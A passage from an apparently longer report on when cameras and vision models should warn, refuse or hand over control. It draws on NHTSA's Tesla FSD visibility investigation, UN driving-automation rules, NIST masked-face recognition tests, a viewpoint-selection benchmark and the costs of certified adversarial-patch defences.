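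In a letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA similarly writes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle. It quotes public claims by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, including that FSD "can operate in all conditions". It also asks about a 2024 change in which Tesla turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

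Much of the letter is about the choice of threshold. NHTSA asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view, decide whether to stay engaged, alert the driver and disengage. It also asks how often the detector was right, how often it missed an obscured view or reported a clear one as obscured, and what Tesla gave up when it reduced false braking in poor visibility. Anyone judging a refusal rule would need these figures, and Tesla has not published them.

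NHTSA picked the nine crashes because visibility was poor, so they include no cases in which the system warned in time, and they give no rate per mile. Tesla also described gaps in its data that prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting.

In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, with six more incidents to examine. Electrek (2026) describes this as the last step before the agency either closes a case or pushes for a recall. The case was still open on 6 August 2026, when NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September, instead of 12 August, to answer eight of its 24 questions, including those on crash details, driver alerts and false braking (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

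### Braking too often and stopping in the wrong place

A more sensitive detector would slow the car or alert the driver needlessly more often. NHTSA has some evidence on how dangerous needless slowing is. On 2 July 2026, it closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). This suggests that Tesla could accept some extra slowing in fog, though unexpected braking is probably more dangerous in fog than on a clear road with attentive drivers behind.

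Stopping completely can be dangerous where other traffic keeps moving. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Model 3 cars that stood still in live freeway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's reports confirm that a driver-assistance system was engaged in each car, but the company redacted the account of what happened. Outsiders can't tell whether the cars stopped because of their cameras, another fault or something the driver did, so the crashes are not evidence about blocked sensors.

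### What driving rules require

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on motorways and the driver may look away until called to take over. The system must have ways to detect conditions that shorten its sensors' range and to compensate for them, for example by not switching on, handing control back to the driver or slowing down.

When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues a transition demand and keeps driving. If the driver does not respond, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It normally waits at least ten seconds after the demand, though a severe failure can justify starting at once. The car turns on its hazard lights and slows down, usually at no more than 4 m/s², until it stops or the driver takes over.

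When a camera fails, a car that meets this regulation must still have enough working sensors, or have already observed enough of the road ahead, to keep driving safely for ten seconds and then brake. The original regulation had the car stop in its own lane. Later amendments allow it to change lanes during the manoeuvre so it can reach the hard shoulder, but it must be able to see the next lane before moving into it.

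FSD falls under a different rule, UN Regulation 171, because its driver remains responsible throughout. Much of that regulation concerns checking that the driver is paying attention, with escalating warnings and, if the driver never reacts, a stop. These measures address inattention, but the drivers in NHTSA's cases may have lacked information. The Dutch authority approved FSD under Regulation 171 in April 2026. Popa reports that it sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't check how it assessed the detection of degraded cameras. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and NHTSA mostly steps in once it suspects a defect.

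ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that occur when every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. A typical example is low sun blinding a working camera. Engineers have to identify such triggering conditions, test the system under them, look for ones they have missed, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard leaves the manufacturer to decide how many missed warnings or false alarms are acceptable.

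It also excludes cybersecurity threats, which have their own standard, ISO/SAE 21434. Different standards therefore cover mud on a speed limit sign and a sticker that an attacker puts in the same place. The system cannot always distinguish the two from camera images, so the engineers working to each standard need to agree on a single response.

### Faces behind masks

A face recognition system at a border gate can refuse more easily, because the traveller is standing still and an officer is nearby. When millions of people began wearing masks in 2020, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measured the effect on face recognition. Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Face recognition accuracy with masks using pre-COVID-19 algorithms*, tested 89 algorithms on 6.2 million photographs of about a million people. They digitally added masks of several shapes and compared each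 masked picture with an unmasked photograph of the same person or of someone else.

Without masks, the most accurate algorithms wrongly rejected the right person (a false non-match) about 0.3% of the time. With masks, this rose to about 5%, and many otherwise competent algorithms wrongly rejected 20% to 50% of people. Masks that covered more of the nose caused more errors. False matches, in which the algorithm accepts the wrong person, stayed about level or fell slightly. The algorithms also failed more often to process masked pictures at all, which amounts to a refusal.

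These mistakes were mostly the safer kind for a gate, since hiding half the face led the algorithms to turn away genuine travellers but seldom to admit impostors. However, an officer then has to check each traveller the gate rejects. If 10,000 travellers use the gates in a day, a rejection rate of 0.3% means 30 checks, 5% means 500, and 35% means 3,500, which would probably overwhelm the officers. A failure to process the picture is more useful to the officer than a false non-match, because it doesn't suggest that the traveller is an impostor.

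By November 2020, when a second NIST report added 65 newer algorithms, some developers had cut their error rates on masked faces by as much as a factor of ten. The best algorithms now made errors on 2.4% to 5% of masked faces. The best in the first test had started at about 5%, so the tenfold gains must have come from developers whose earlier algorithms did much worse. Some of the errors in the first test therefore came from a lack of suitable training, much as they did for the image classifiers that misread pictures with blank squares. But even the best algorithms still rejected several times as many masked people as the best had rejected without masks, as one would expect when real evidence is missing.

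The second report also compared masked faces with other masked faces, which produced more dangerous errors. With a couple of exceptions, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common as when the stored photograph showed an uncovered face. If one stranger in 100,000 could normally unlock a phone, between 10 and 100 in 100,000 could do so when its owner had registered with a mask on. Two people in similar masks look alike across half the face, and the algorithm may count that as evidence that they are the same person. A phone maker can avoid this by refusing to register a covered face, which delays the owner by a few seconds.

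The masks were digital, so the tests left out creases, shadows and poor fit, and the figures are six years old. They still support having an officer at the gate ask the traveller to lower the mask, so the system doesn't have to recognise a partly covered face.

### Looking again from a better position

Few systems can get an obstacle moved, but some can move the camera. SpatialUncertain, the benchmark with hidden furniture in rendered rooms, measures how much this helps in its perspective test, where nothing is hidden. The model has to compare the real sizes of two objects of the same kind, such as two chairs. The camera is much closer to one chair, which therefore looks bigger even though it is the same size or smaller.

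Zhang and colleagues gave the model different kinds of extra help. A second picture, taken from about the same distance to both objects, raised correct judgements from 25 to 51. A depth map, which records how far away the scene is at each pixel, raised them only to 33. The paper's text gives no unit for these figures, but they are almost certainly percentages, like the study's other scores.

If so, the depth map made the model answer more often, and the additional answers were split evenly between right and wrong. Wrong answers that followed the apparent size also rose, from 57 to 65, so refusals and other replies must have fallen from 18 to 2. Depth given as text mostly made the model more likely to reply that it could not tell. More data from the same bad position is therefore a poor substitute for a better position, at least for models that have not learned to use depth.

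A robot also has to detect when it needs another view and choose where to look from. In a test that asked models to choose the most useful of five views, GPT-5.4 was right 70.9% of the time and GPT-5-mini 53.7%, compared with 20% by chance. In a harder version, the models first saw a misleading view and could succeed either by answering correctly or by declining to answer and then picking the best view. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 28.5% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 34.1%, about the same as the 30% expected from random choices. The models could often pick a good view when told to, but seldom detected that they needed one.

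InternVL3-8B scored zero on the harder version, although it gave the right size relation in 29.0% of cases in the ordinary test. The stated rules count such answers as successes, so the two tests must have differed in some way, perhaps in their prompts, and the exact scores deserve little weight.

In this experiment, the designers also knew that the second view was good. A car in fog has no such view, because the next 50 metres are just as foggy. Dirt on a lens is easier to deal with, since the car can wash it off. In its letter, NHTSA mentions that Tesla's release notes for December 2024 announced better camera cleaning for blocked views.

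### Certified warnings on a moving car

The warning systems with mathematical guarantees could in principle signal when a car should not rely on an image. In *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (VehicleSec, 2023), Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues proposed such guarantees as "a future standard" for designing and building vehicles that use AI because, they argued, a car must not fail unexpectedly.

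The best defences in the survey needed 10 to 100 times as much computation as an undefended model. Most of them only label whole pictures, while a car has to find objects, track them and locate itself. One exception is ObjectSeeker, which uses masks to protect a detector against patches that hide objects. Unlike most masking defences, it does not need to know the patch's size or shape in advance. This matters on a road because a sticker takes up more of the picture as the car approaches.

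HiCert, the defence that also warns when hiding part of the picture leaves the classifier unsure, took 155 milliseconds per picture with 36 masks. A car at 110 km/h travels 4.7 metres in that time, which is a tolerable delay for reading a sign. But a car with eight cameras, each taking 30 pictures a second, would need about 37 graphics cards like the one used in the tests to check every picture, or about five with four masks, which give more false alarms. Real camera pictures are also much larger than the 224-pixel ones in these tests. Checking only the part of the picture that contains a sign would reduce the work, but then the detector that finds the sign would need a guarantee too.

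False alarms may be harder to fix than speed. Under the basic agreement rule, about 23% of the German traffic signs in the HiCert study would cause a warning even though the classifier had read them correctly. At that rate, a driver who passes 40 signs an hour would get about nine needless warnings an hour and would soon ignore them.

A car could handle many of these warnings without involving the driver. It could wait for a few more frames of the sign, compare the reading with a map, or keep to the lower of the possible limits. Xiang and colleagues ask whether a vehicle could use depth data when it cannot certify what the camera shows. Each fallback needs its own check, because an attacker who can trigger the warning at will can also trigger the fallback. If the fallback is to drop from 70 to 30 on a motorway, a sticker on a sign could cause a collision even if the car misreads nothing.

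There is no public evidence that any carmaker has put a certified patch defence into a production vehicle. A carmaker with limited computing power may have good reason to work on other warnings first. All nine crashes on NHTSA's list happened in conditions such as glare, fog or dust, which can affect most or all of the picture. A typical patch certificate would not have protected the drivers in those crashes, because it covers a small square and assumes that every other pixel is unchanged.
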